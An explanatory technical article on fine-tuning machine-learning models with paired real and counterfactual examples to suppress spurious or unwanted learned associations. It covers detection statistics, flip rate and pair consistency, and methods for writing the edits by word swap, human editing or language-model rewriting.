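# Fine-tuning on paired real and counterfactual examples to suppress a model's learned associations

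## What the datasets are and why they might work

Fine-tuning on paired real and counterfactual examples is a way to stop a trained machine-learning model from relying on learned associations when it should answer from its input. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Here, the dataset pairs real examples with counterfactual ones. The counterfactual examples are edited or generated versions of the real ones, chosen so that a model relying on the learned associations gets many of them wrong.

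The simplest case is film reviews. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained simple word-weighting classifiers on about 1,700 IMDb reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The top predictors included "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" for negative ones, though both words name a genre and neither shows whether the reviewer liked the film. The researchers then paid crowd workers to reverse each review's verdict, keeping the text coherent and making only the necessary changes. A worker who turns a complaint about a horror film into a recommendation has no reason to change the word "horror", so the word now also appears under the opposite label. In the combined data, "horror" predicts neither verdict, and classifiers trained on both sets give it little weight. Training on the rewritten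 reviews alone would not solve the problem, because in them the genre words predict the opposite verdicts.

An association here is a regularity that a model learned in training and uses when it answers, whether or not it should. The cue is the input feature that triggers it, such as a word, a photograph's background, a person's name or a writing style. A correlation in the training data does not prove that a model has a corresponding association. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a model trained on MNLI may or may not rely on it.

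A real example is a training instance collected from the world. A counterfactual example is an instance generated or edited to differ from a real one in a chosen way.

### Two kinds of pair

The edit can change either what determines the answer or the cue. The table shows both edits on an invented one-line review in which "romantic" is the cue.

| Version | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Real example | A romantic drama with a superb cast and a lively script. | Positive |
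| Counterfactual, label-flipping | A romantic drama with a wooden cast and a lifeless script. | Negative |
| Counterfactual, label-preserving | A crime drama with a superb cast and a lively script. | Positive |

The two examples in a label-flipping pair share the cue but differ in what determines the answer, so their correct answers differ. The examples in a label-preserving pair differ only in the cue, so they have the same correct answer. A model's flip rate is the share of label-preserving pairs on which its answer changes, and lower is better.

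The choice between label-preserving and label-flipping pairs depends partly on what the builder knows. Label-preserving pairs require the builder to identify a cue in advance, such as "romantic", and swap it for another, such as "crime". Label-flipping pairs can work without this knowledge. The workers who rewrote the IMDb reviews had no list of suspect words, yet their edits also neutralised "will", "my" and "has", which the classifiers had associated with positive reviews, because reversing a verdict did not require changing those words. However, label-flipping requires someone to understand what determines the label in every example and rewrite it.

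A model that answers from the cue alone gives the same answer to both halves of a label-flipping pair, so it must get one of them wrong. Such datasets are adversarial in the sense that their builders choose examples because the association fails on them. The word has two other uses in machine learning. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an input, often invisible to a person, that an algorithm computes to change a model's output without changing the correct answer. Adversarial training can mean training two networks against each other, for instance one that produces images and one that is trained to distinguish them from photographs.

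*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025) uses minimal edits that change a classifier's decision but leave the input looking like plausible data. Each edited input is labelled with the incorrect class that the edit induced, yet classifiers trained on these examples showed less bias towards spurious cues. These examples are a borderline case, because a counterfactual example as defined above carries the label that a competent reader would give it.

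### Three kinds of association

The simplest kind of learned association links a surface cue to a label, such as the word "romantic" to praise. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in images, where pneumonia detectors relied on the metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

A second kind of association links a social attribute to a stereotype or a preference. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to. These systems linked "she" to a nurse more accurately than to a carpenter, in sentences where the pronoun's gender had no bearing on the answer. An automated résumé filter that favors male engineers because its training text mentions more of them has the same fault.

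The third kind of association links a named entity to a remembered fact. Suppose a language model is given an article announcing a company's new chief executive, and a user asks who runs the company according to the article. If the model names the former executive, it is using parametric knowledge, which means facts stored in its weights rather than given in the prompt. A label-flipping pair for this case keeps the company's name but changes the executive's name in the article, which changes the correct answer.

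Researchers often call unwanted associations spurious, but the term fits only some of these. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation as a label and an attribute for which P(label | attribute) differs from P(label). This definition alone covers "excellent" as well as "horror". Kaushik and colleagues' causal criterion separates the two words. Under it, a feature is spuriously correlated with a label if changing the feature would not change whether the label applies. Changing a genre word does not change a review's verdict, and changing a pronoun's gender does not change the correct label in Zhao and colleagues' sentences. The term does not fit a remembered fact, which may be true and is the right thing to use when no article is present. Such a fact becomes unwanted when the task is to report what an article says.

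### The balancing argument

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, but 95% of the reviews containing "romantic" are. A model with no information about a romantic review can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. A model that has learned only to give "positive" a probability of 95% when the word appears has an average loss of about 0.20 on those reviews. The loss is the same whether the reduction came from the genre or from the reviewer's opinion. According to Ye and colleagues, ordinary training will favour the genre cue if it is easier to learn than the opinion. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning updates likewise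 cannot separate what made the task learnable from what merely accompanied it.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which reviews the model gets wrong. A model that labels every review containing "romantic" as positive is right on 95% of them and wrong on all the negative ones. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of class and cue where it does worst, is zero.

Suppose every review containing "romantic" is now paired with one that keeps the word but has the opposite label. A hundred real reviews, 95 positive and 5 negative, gain a hundred partners, 5 positive and 95 negative. Half the reviews containing the word are now positive, so the best loss obtainable from the word alone is back at 0.69 and the model gains nothing by using it. A model that still gives "positive" a 95% probability for all of these reviews has an average loss of about 1.52, so training now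 discourages that prediction.

How well the pairs balance the data depends on how many reviews have a partner. If only one romantic review in ten has one, the word still predicts praise about 87% of the time. In the partners alone, it predicts blame 95% of the time, so training without the originals risks overcorrection, pushing the model past the correct level of reliance into the opposite error. Label-preserving pairs balance the data in a slightly different way. If every review appears once as a romance and once as a crime film, each genre has the same share of positive reviews as the whole dataset. Genre then adds no information, even if that share isn't 50%.

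Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed the effect of this incentive in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. As they trained a pronoun-linking system and a language model on ordinary text, the models' association between occupations and gender grew stronger while the loss fell. Adding label-preserving pairs to the training data limited that growth.

One puzzle remains, since reviews also contain words of judgement, and a model that read those properly would seem to have no use for genre. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation from a small linear model. A hidden common cause z influences both the feature that matters, x₁, and a harmless one, x₂:

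x₁ = b·z + noise, x₂ = c·z + noise, y = a·x₁ + noise

Ordinary regression of y on both features gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight zero if x₁ is measured perfectly. With measurement error on x₁, the weight on x₂ becomes a fraction whose numerator is a·b·c multiplied by the variance of z and the variance of the error, because x₂ provides indirect information about x₁. The researchers suggest that the imperfect representations a network learns from limited data act like measurement error. Producing one positive and one negative version of a review amounts to setting x₁ by hand, which removes its dependence on z. This makes b zero, so the weight on x₂ is also zero, however noisy x₁ is. They describe the analysis as speculative, and real prose is much more complex than a two-variable regression.

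### Two assumptions

The argument assumes that the edits change only what they should. For gender, Lu and colleagues say that the two halves of a pair should differ only, or nearly only, in how they express gender. Edits based on word lists easily violate this requirement. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows a dictionary swap that turns a woman's "Bachelor of Science" into a man's "Spinster of Science", and another that changes "he" to "she" but leaves the name Mark in place. If such errors occur only in the generated half of the data, they become a source artefact, a trace that lets a model distinguish generated examples from real ones and learn to treat them differently.

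It also assumes that a model will drop an association it has already learned once the training data stops rewarding it, and there is some reason to doubt this. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on small photographs, 60% of which contained a tiny box whose position indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,500 photographs with no box. With a medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model scored 75.7% on photographs without boxes, but it still relied on the box when there was one. Its accuracy fell to 23.6% when the researchers put the boxes back in random positions. When they kept the box and replaced the photograph beneath it, the model still gave the box's class 83.4% of the time.

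That experiment is a harder test than paired data would be. The fine-tuning photographs had no boxes, so training didn't penalise the model for relying on them, whereas label-flipping pairs keep the cue present and penalise reliance on it. Even so, *SWiFT* (2025) reports inconsistent results from fine-tuning on data reweighted for balance, and concludes that reweighting alone is insufficient once a model has learned strong spurious correlations. The penalty also lasts only as long as the model gets pairs wrong. A large model might fit the pairs by memorising them, or by learning an exception while keeping the old association.

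How well the pairs work probably also depends on how deeply the model has learned the association. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) separates correlations that a language model learns in pre-training, its initial training on a very large body of text, from those that fine-tuning introduces. Balanced pairs can keep a correlation from forming during fine-tuning, but they have to reverse one that the model already learned in pre-training.

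### Origins

The approach was first applied to gender. Zhao and colleagues found that in OntoNotes, a standard corpus for training pronoun-linking systems, over 80% of the entities headed by a gendered pronoun were male. They made a second copy of the corpus with the genders swapped and trained on both copies. Lu and colleagues, working independently in the same year, gave the technique its usual name, counterfactual data augmentation. They defined it generally as adding, for every input x with label y, an edited input c(x) with the same label, so the pairs are label-preserving.

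Swapping words in this way works better in English than in most languages. In Spanish, changing the gender of *el ingeniero experto* means changing every word, to *la ingeniera experta*. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues gave this example in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019), and built a model to infer which other words must change when one noun does.

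Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton then used human editors instead of automatic swaps, and had them make edits that changed the label rather than preserving it. Besides film reviews, they covered natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one editor changed the sentence to be judged from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Later work differs on whether to keep the original sentences. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes one-sided augmentation, which trains on the counterfactual sentences only, from two-sided augmentation, which keeps both and so gives the model pairs.

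### Suppression and removal

Fine-tuning may suppress an association, so that it no longer shows in outputs under the conditions tested, or remove it, so that the model no longer holds it in a form that could influence outputs under any condition. A model that passes every test could have changed in either way.

The distinction comes from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget particular training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates methods meant to eliminate the influence of data on a model's parameters from methods that act on its outputs, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable. In principle, unlearning has a clear standard for removal, which *Position* (2026) describes as the model that would have resulted from training without the data in question. An association such as "romantic means praise" has no such standard,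 because it is spread over thousands of otherwise useful reviews that nobody wants to delete.

Removal is also much harder to establish than suppression. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, and irreversible erasure is difficult to guarantee. A model's outputs can't confirm removal either. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) and *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) both study models that retain information their outputs no longer show.

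Whether fine-tuning removes an association or only suppresses it affects how far users can rely on a good test score. Suppression is enough for a company that runs the review classifier on more IMDb reviews, because the test conditions match the conditions of use. But if a company fine-tunes the classifier again on its own book reviews, the score is less reliable, because the new training could revive a suppressed association that nobody tested for.

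Removing a learned association completely is not always desirable. The fact that a film is a romance may be useful to a film classifier, and a language model that no longer stored who runs a company would be worse at answering questions about it when the prompt includes no article. For stored facts, the aim is to suppress what the model has learned only when the prompt supplies the answer.

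## Finding and measuring the association

Before generating counterfactual examples, developers need evidence that the model relies on a particular cue. They can examine the training data for cues the model could have learned, then check its answers on chosen examples to see which of those cues it uses.

### Word-label statistics

The simplest search counts which words go with which labels. Ranking words by the share of their occurrences that carry a given label favours rare ones, since a word that appears four times can easily have the same label each time. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, therefore used local mutual information (LMI), which also takes account of frequency:

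LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the share of all word occurrences in the dataset that are w in an example labelled l. The fraction compares how common the label is among occurrences of w with how common it is overall. The table applies the formula to an invented set of film reviews with a million word occurrences, half of them in positive reviews. Its last column replaces p(w, l) with the logarithm of the raw count.

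| Word | Occurrences | Share in positive reviews | LMI for "positive" (millionths) | Log-frequency LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 52% | 1,020 | 0.4 |
| romantic | 200 | 95% | 122 | 3.4 |
| swashbuckling | 4 | 100% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Plain LMI ranks "the" first because the word is so common. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports the same problem in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Plain LMI ranked "in the" as the top two-word phrase for the "contradiction" label, although only 42% of the phrase's occurrences had that label. The logarithmic version ranked "nobody is" first, a phrase that appeared only in contradictions.

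Such lists miss many cues. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) notes that even the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences took many different shortcuts. Word counts also can't capture cues such as length. UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava, has a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose patterns as one-line programs that return true or false. It keeps patterns whose link to a label is statistically significant and holds on a second portion of the data. For MNLI, it reduced 625 candidates to ten, including one that checks whether the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. It still misses topic and style because they can't be written as simple programs.

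Another check is to train a classifier on only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. Schuster and colleagues did this with FEVER, a dataset of claims labelled by whether accompanying evidence supports them, refutes them or does neither. A classifier that saw only the claims scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Facts learned from other text could account for part of that score, so they also trained a simpler claim-only classifier, once with pretrained word representations and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing came from the wording of the claims. The phrase most strongly associated with "refuted" was "did not", probably because workers often wrote false claims by negating true ones.

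These results establish that the dataset permits a shortcut. A model that sees the claim and the evidence may still read both.

### Screening the model

Real examples are most informative when the cue points to the wrong label. UNMASK's screening test measures how often the model predicts the label associated with the cue on training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. It compares that rate with the rate among examples without the cue.

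Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels 60 of 200 negative reviews containing "romantic" as positive, and 20 of 200 negative reviews without the word. The rates are 30% and 10%. If the word made no difference, both groups would share the pooled rate of 80 in 400, or 20%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.04

The observed difference of 0.2 is five times the standard error, so z = 5. The test is one-sided because only a higher rate when the cue is present suggests reliance on it. UNMASK requires a p-value below 0.01, or a z above about 2.33. The control reviews in this example are also negative, because correct "positive" answers to positive reviews would inflate the control rate.

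A model can pass this test without relying on the cue. For example, critics may write milder negative reviews of romances, and a model could misread those even with the word deleted. The test was also lenient in practice. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers often fine-tune as classifiers, and all ten MNLI patterns passed on both.

### Verifying a cue by removing it

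UNMASK next pairs an example with a GPT-4o rewrite that removes the cue but keeps the correct label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. UNMASK then measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the cue's label. It counts the cue as exploited if that probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

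By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing the words the two sentences shared lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15 points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8. Three patterns that BERT used had little effect on RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same data. Builders therefore have to test the model they plan to fine-tune, since results from another model may not carry over.

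The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, pairs a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. It failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is probably true, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because the models may use the pattern without the test detecting it. Only 27 examples reached the test, and the average drop was 7.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured.

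The negative result is clearer for sentiment. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" had an average odds ratio of about 5 in two sets of film reviews, but BERT relied on none of the thirteen word patterns the researchers could test. Removing them changed its probabilities by less than one point on average. The edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words, which BERT evidently used too. When the researchers rebalanced the IMDb data on these words and retrained the classifier's last layer, accuracy on IMDb barely changed, but accuracy on a set of tweets fell from 79.0% to 75.3%. They ran this experiment only once, but it suggests that correcting for a cue the model does not rely on can do harm.

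One weakness of verification by editing is that an edit may change the correct label. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 accepted inference edits kept the correct label, counting borderline cases as failures. If a tenth of the edits turn a contradiction into something milder, even a perfect model's average probability of "contradiction" would fall by up to ten percentage points, which is more than some of the measured effects. However, RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed under the same edits for three of the patterns, so altered labels are unlikely to explain most of BERT's response to those patterns.

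The other weakness is that almost any rewording changes a model's output a little. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same percentage of the text but leaves the factor under study unchanged. On MedPerturb, a set of altered medical texts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against this baseline. The method still detected gender bias in a dataset of short biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect. It may miss some, because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too high. UNMASK compares each example only with its own edited version, so a builder who copies its method should add the paraphrases.

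### Flip rate and pair consistency

Average accuracy over a whole test set hides reliance on the association even more. If 100 of 1,000 reviews contain "romantic" and five of those are negative, a model that labels all 100 positive loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

The flip rate avoids this problem, because if the model's answer changes across a label-preserving pair, at least one of the two answers is wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines the label flip rate more broadly, as the share of edited questions on which the model's answer changes, whether or not it should. A high rate is desirable on label-flipping pairs, so readers need to know the type of pair to interpret a reported flip rate.

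The flip rate also ignores changes that do not cross the decision threshold. A model whose probability of "positive" drops from 95% to 55% has reacted strongly to the cue, but its answer stays the same. *Compared to What?* found that the flip rate is much less powerful than measures of how far the whole distribution of answers shifts on each example. A builder with access to the model's probabilities should record both.

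Language models that sample their answers have to be run repeatedly, because an answer can change by chance. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) samples an answer with all the supplied texts present, then withholds one text and samples four more. The procedure is suited to facts that a model may remember. For example, if a model names the same chief executive with and without an article, its answer does not show that it used the article. The test article therefore has to name someone the model would not name without it.

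For label-flipping pairs, the corresponding measure is pair consistency, the share of pairs in which the model answers both members correctly. Román Jaimes built such pairs from SNLI by keeping the second sentence, which contained the cue, and rewriting the first so that the label changed. His classifier scored 89.4% on the original test data and 81.6% on the members of these pairs, but its consistency was 63.5%. A classifier trained on the second sentence alone still scored 49.3%. Its consistency was zero because both members of a pair have the same second sentence, so it gave them the same answer.

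The gap between 81.6% and 63.5% also indicates what kind of errors the model made. Accuracy counts every member separately, so

consistency = 2 × accuracy − 1 + share of pairs with both members wrong

These figures imply that the model got both members wrong in about 0.3% of pairs. If it had missed 18.4% of members at random, the share would be about 3.4%. In nearly every pair it failed, it got exactly one member right, as a model relying on the shared sentence would. A model that overlooked small edits to the first sentence would produce the same pattern, so consistency should be used alongside the removal test and cannot replace it.

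### Which of two features a model learns

A dataset often contains several features that predict the label equally well, and it would help to know in advance which one a model will learn. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested which of two features it learned when they coincided perfectly in the training data. In one case, the training passages were either Spanish code or English prose. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, and found that it had learned to distinguish the languages.

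They repeated this for 663 pairs of 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score. The difference between two scores predicts how strongly, in log-odds, the classifier will favor one feature over the other. The scores correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favor in 92.4% of the pairs left out of the calculation. The language of a passage and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies is likely to learn some other feature that accompanies lies in its training data.

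The experiments measured strength in two ways, by fine-tuning the whole model and by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The two sets of strengths agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.63, so a weak probe result does not show that a builder can ignore a cue. A probe's strength for a feature depends almost entirely on how far that feature moves the activations averaged over the passage. Fine-tuning can also change what the model attends to, which may let it exploit a cue that occurs once and barely affects the average, such as a planted random string. In support of this explanation, activations just before the model answers tracked the fine-tuning strengths more closely, with a correlation of 0.85, but the researchers could not establish the exact cause.

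Real correlations are rarely perfect, which limits how far these strengths apply to ordinary datasets. The write-up puts the chance that its overall story is correct at around 80%. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, so a measurement from a single training run can mislead.

### Choosing the target level of reliance

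The target strength for a cue's association with a label is often zero, but not always. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes cues by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's correct label would change if the cue were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so the model should ignore it. The word "not" in an inference problem has high necessity and low sufficiency. Deleting it often changes the correct answer, and the model's answer should then change too.

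A word's correlation with the label does not show whether a model should rely on that word, so *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) treats what a feature predicts and whether it should matter as separate questions. Changing a social attribute usually should not change the model's prediction, but there are exceptions. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) points out that replacing "black power" with "white power" can make a harmless comment toxic. A flip rate should exclude such pairs, because it would count a correct change of answer as an error.

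Using a necessary cue is a fault only when the model relies on it alone. Label-flipping pairs test for this by keeping the cue fixed while other changes flip the label, but those changes can make the examples harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model scored 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. HANS uses grammatical constructions that are rare in MNLI, so part of the lower score may reflect unfamiliar grammar. Using two test sets built in different ways gives a fairer estimate than using either one alone.

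The task doesn't always determine how much a model should rely on a cue. A longer answer, for example, may be better because it explains more, or it may only be padded. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, and uses as its target the rate at which people prefer the version with more of the cue. This rate is based on three judgements of each of 100 pairs per cue. With 100 pairs, a preference rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so training a model to match it exactly would be a mistake. Removing all reliance on the cue would be overcorrection if people have good reason to use it.

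Relying on remembered facts is unwanted only when the prompt supplies the answer, so a builder has to set a target and measure the model with and without the article in the prompt.

### What to record before training

To show later that fine-tuning worked, the builder needs a baseline from the same model, prompts and sampling settings. For each cue, the builder should record the flip rate and probability shift on label-preserving pairs, the probability shift on matched paraphrases, and the pair consistency on label-flipping pairs. The baseline should also include accuracy on ordinary test data and on every combination of class and cue, because training can improve results on the pairs while making the model worse elsewhere. It should also cover cues that the dataset will not target, in case the model starts relying on one of them instead.

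The test pairs have to stay out of the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava kept all their edited examples for evaluation, partly because edits can leave source artefacts. A person should check a sample of the pairs and record how many have the intended label, because labelling errors limit how good any score can be.

The number of pairs determines how small an improvement the test can detect. With 100 pairs, a flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six points, so a fall to 5% after training could be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about two points. Before seeing the fine-tuned model's results, the builder should also write down the target for each cue and how close a result must be to count as success.

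## Writing the counterfactual examples

A useful counterfactual example changes the feature the builder meant to change, keeps everything else the same, and has the right label for the new text. The table shows how rewrites can fail. In this example, the builder wants a negative partner for the invented review "A romantic drama with a superb cast and a lively script", and wants to keep the word "romantic".

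| Rewrite labelled "negative" | Fault |
|---|---|
| A romantic drama with a superb cast and a lively script, though it runs a little long. | The review is still positive, so the old label remains true. |
| Sadly, this romantic drama, which I saw last night with two friends, has a wooden cast and a lifeless script. | The verdict changed, but so did the length and tone. |
| A romantic drama with a wooden cast and a lively script. | The verdict is now mixed, and readers would disagree about the label. |

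A failed edit does more damage in a label-flipping pair, where it produces a wrong label, than in a label-preserving pair. If "crime" replaces "romantic" in a label-preserving pair but the review still describes a wedding, the label is right and the model just learns little from the pair. Unintended changes matter most when they recur. If negative rewrites are usually longer than the originals, length becomes a new cue for the negative label.

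The requirements can also conflict, because changing one word may make a sentence implausible unless other words change too. Each method of writing the examples handles this conflict differently.

### Word swaps

A word-swap rule replaces every word on a list with its counterpart, so "My husband works as a nurse" becomes "My wife works as a nurse". The rule takes almost no compute and barely affects length or tone. It suits label-preserving pairs, where the builder already knows the correct answer.

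Swaps fail when the rest of the sentence depends on the swapped word. "He shaved off his beard" becomes "She shaved off her beard", which is grammatical but rare in real text. Training on many swapped sentences can make a model worse at language modelling. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, plain swaps lowered BERT's language modelling score from 79.9 to 68.4 and GPT-2's from 77.5 to 69.6. The score is the percentage of test items on which a model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one.

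The paper's own method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words and then has a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase each sentence with more context. It also filters the results by how uncertain the target model, the one being fine-tuned, is about them. For each sentence, it samples several rephrasings and groups those with the same meaning. It then calculates

uncertainty ≈ −(1/|C|) · Σ log p(Cⱼ | x)

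where x is the sentence, Cⱼ is a group of rephrasings, and p is the probability that the target model gives to that group. Context-CDA discards the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.

Language modelling scores recovered to 78.7 for BERT and 75.3 for GPT-2. The reduction in bias compared with plain swaps was smaller. BERT preferred the stereotypical completion on 60.0% of items before training, 58.6% after plain swaps and 57.8% after Context-CDA, where 50% would indicate no bias. For GPT-2, the figures were 63.2%, 57.3% and 56.1%.

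The added context makes the new sentence more fluent, but it also means that the sentence differs from the original in more than gender. Filtering out uncertain sentences is also risky because, according to the paper, it may remove complex but valuable examples. A model may even be uncertain about a sentence because it contradicts the stereotype, in which case the filter discards an example needed for training.

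### Human edits

People can work out which parts of a text determine its label and change only those. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows one of the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected for SNLI. The first sentence describes a woman talking on a cellphone by the ocean. The sentence to be judged was "She talks to her boyfriend about plans that night", which may or may not be true given the first. The editor replaced it with "He has a conversation on her phone outdoors" to contradict the first sentence.

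This short edit shows that human work also needs checking. The contradiction depends on one pronoun, and "he" beside "her phone" makes the sentence confusing. If many editors took the same shortcut, a mismatched pronoun would become a cue for "contradiction", much as "did not" became a cue for false claims in FEVER. A builder can look for such cues by counting the words that editors add and remove under each label.

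The main obstacle to writing counterfactual examples by hand is that people have to edit every new dataset, so researchers turned to automatic methods. Human editing makes the most sense for small datasets, or where only an expert can tell what determines the label.

### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can edit thousands of texts from a single instruction. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of film reviews and change nothing else. The model turned "This movie is ridiculous" into "This movie is amazing", but it also reversed the reviewer's remarks about people who disagreed.

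Other rewrites were less successful. One reviewer had given a film a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. GPT-4o changed "worst movie" to "best movie" but left the rating, so the review still contained evidence for the old label. In another test, the instruction was only to change whether a review began with a vowel, but GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". Reading a few outputs will usually show whether the intended feature changed, but Reber and colleagues warn that it is less reliable for finding unintended changes.

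CoBA, a system by Jin and colleagues, restricts what the language model may edit. It first trains several classifiers on the original data and finds the words that most affect each one's predictions. It treats words that matter to most of the classifiers as essential to the label, and words that matter only to a minority as suspected cues. Builders can also add cues they already know about.

A language model then breaks the text into triples of subject, relation and object. "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The model rewrites triples that contain essential words to fit the opposite label and keeps those that contain suspected cues. CoBA shuffles the remaining triples, deletes a few, and has the language model write a new text from the result.

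Jin and colleagues tested BERT on human-edited examples. Adding CoBA's examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2% on film reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% on SNLI. With examples from AutoCAD, an earlier automatic method that makes smaller edits, BERT reached 86.1% and 75.6%, so most of the gain does not depend on CoBA's triples.

The majority vote can fail because classifiers trained on the same data can all learn the same cue. If most of them rely on "romantic", CoBA will treat the word as essential and may edit it out. Adding "romantic" to the list of cues by hand creates a different problem, because CoBA keeps any triple that contains a listed cue. The triple (the film, is, a superb romantic drama) would then survive unchanged in a review meant to be negative. Jin and colleagues say they did not extensively evaluate the accuracy of the triples or the rebuilt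 texts.

### Rewriting twice

Language models also make changes unrelated to the instruction. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, so comparing an original text with its rewrite measures the combined effect of the requested change and the corrected typos.

Reber and colleagues' protocol, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), has a language model rewrite a text twice, first to change an attribute and then to change it back. RATE compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison.

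Let R(y) be the score that a reward model gives to text y, and let Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) be rewrites without and with the attribute. For a text that has the attribute, the two estimates of its effect are

one rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text that lacks the attribute, RATE uses R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). Averaging over all the texts gives the attribute's overall effect.

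Reber and colleagues tested the protocol by estimating how much beginning a film review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, an effect that should be close to zero. They first added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, while RATE gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite error grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE stayed near zero.

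The proof that RATE is unbiased needs two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. Length could violate the first assumption, because a model that shortens a review deletes details and has to invent new ones when it lengthens the review again. However, when researchers tested the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, RATE correctly estimated almost no effect, even when they made long reviews much more likely to be positive.

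Side effects that appear in both rewrites cancel out when the two are compared, but they remain in the text. For example, when GPT-4o restored the original opening of the girlfriend review, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites then contained the same error, and neither was faithful to the original.

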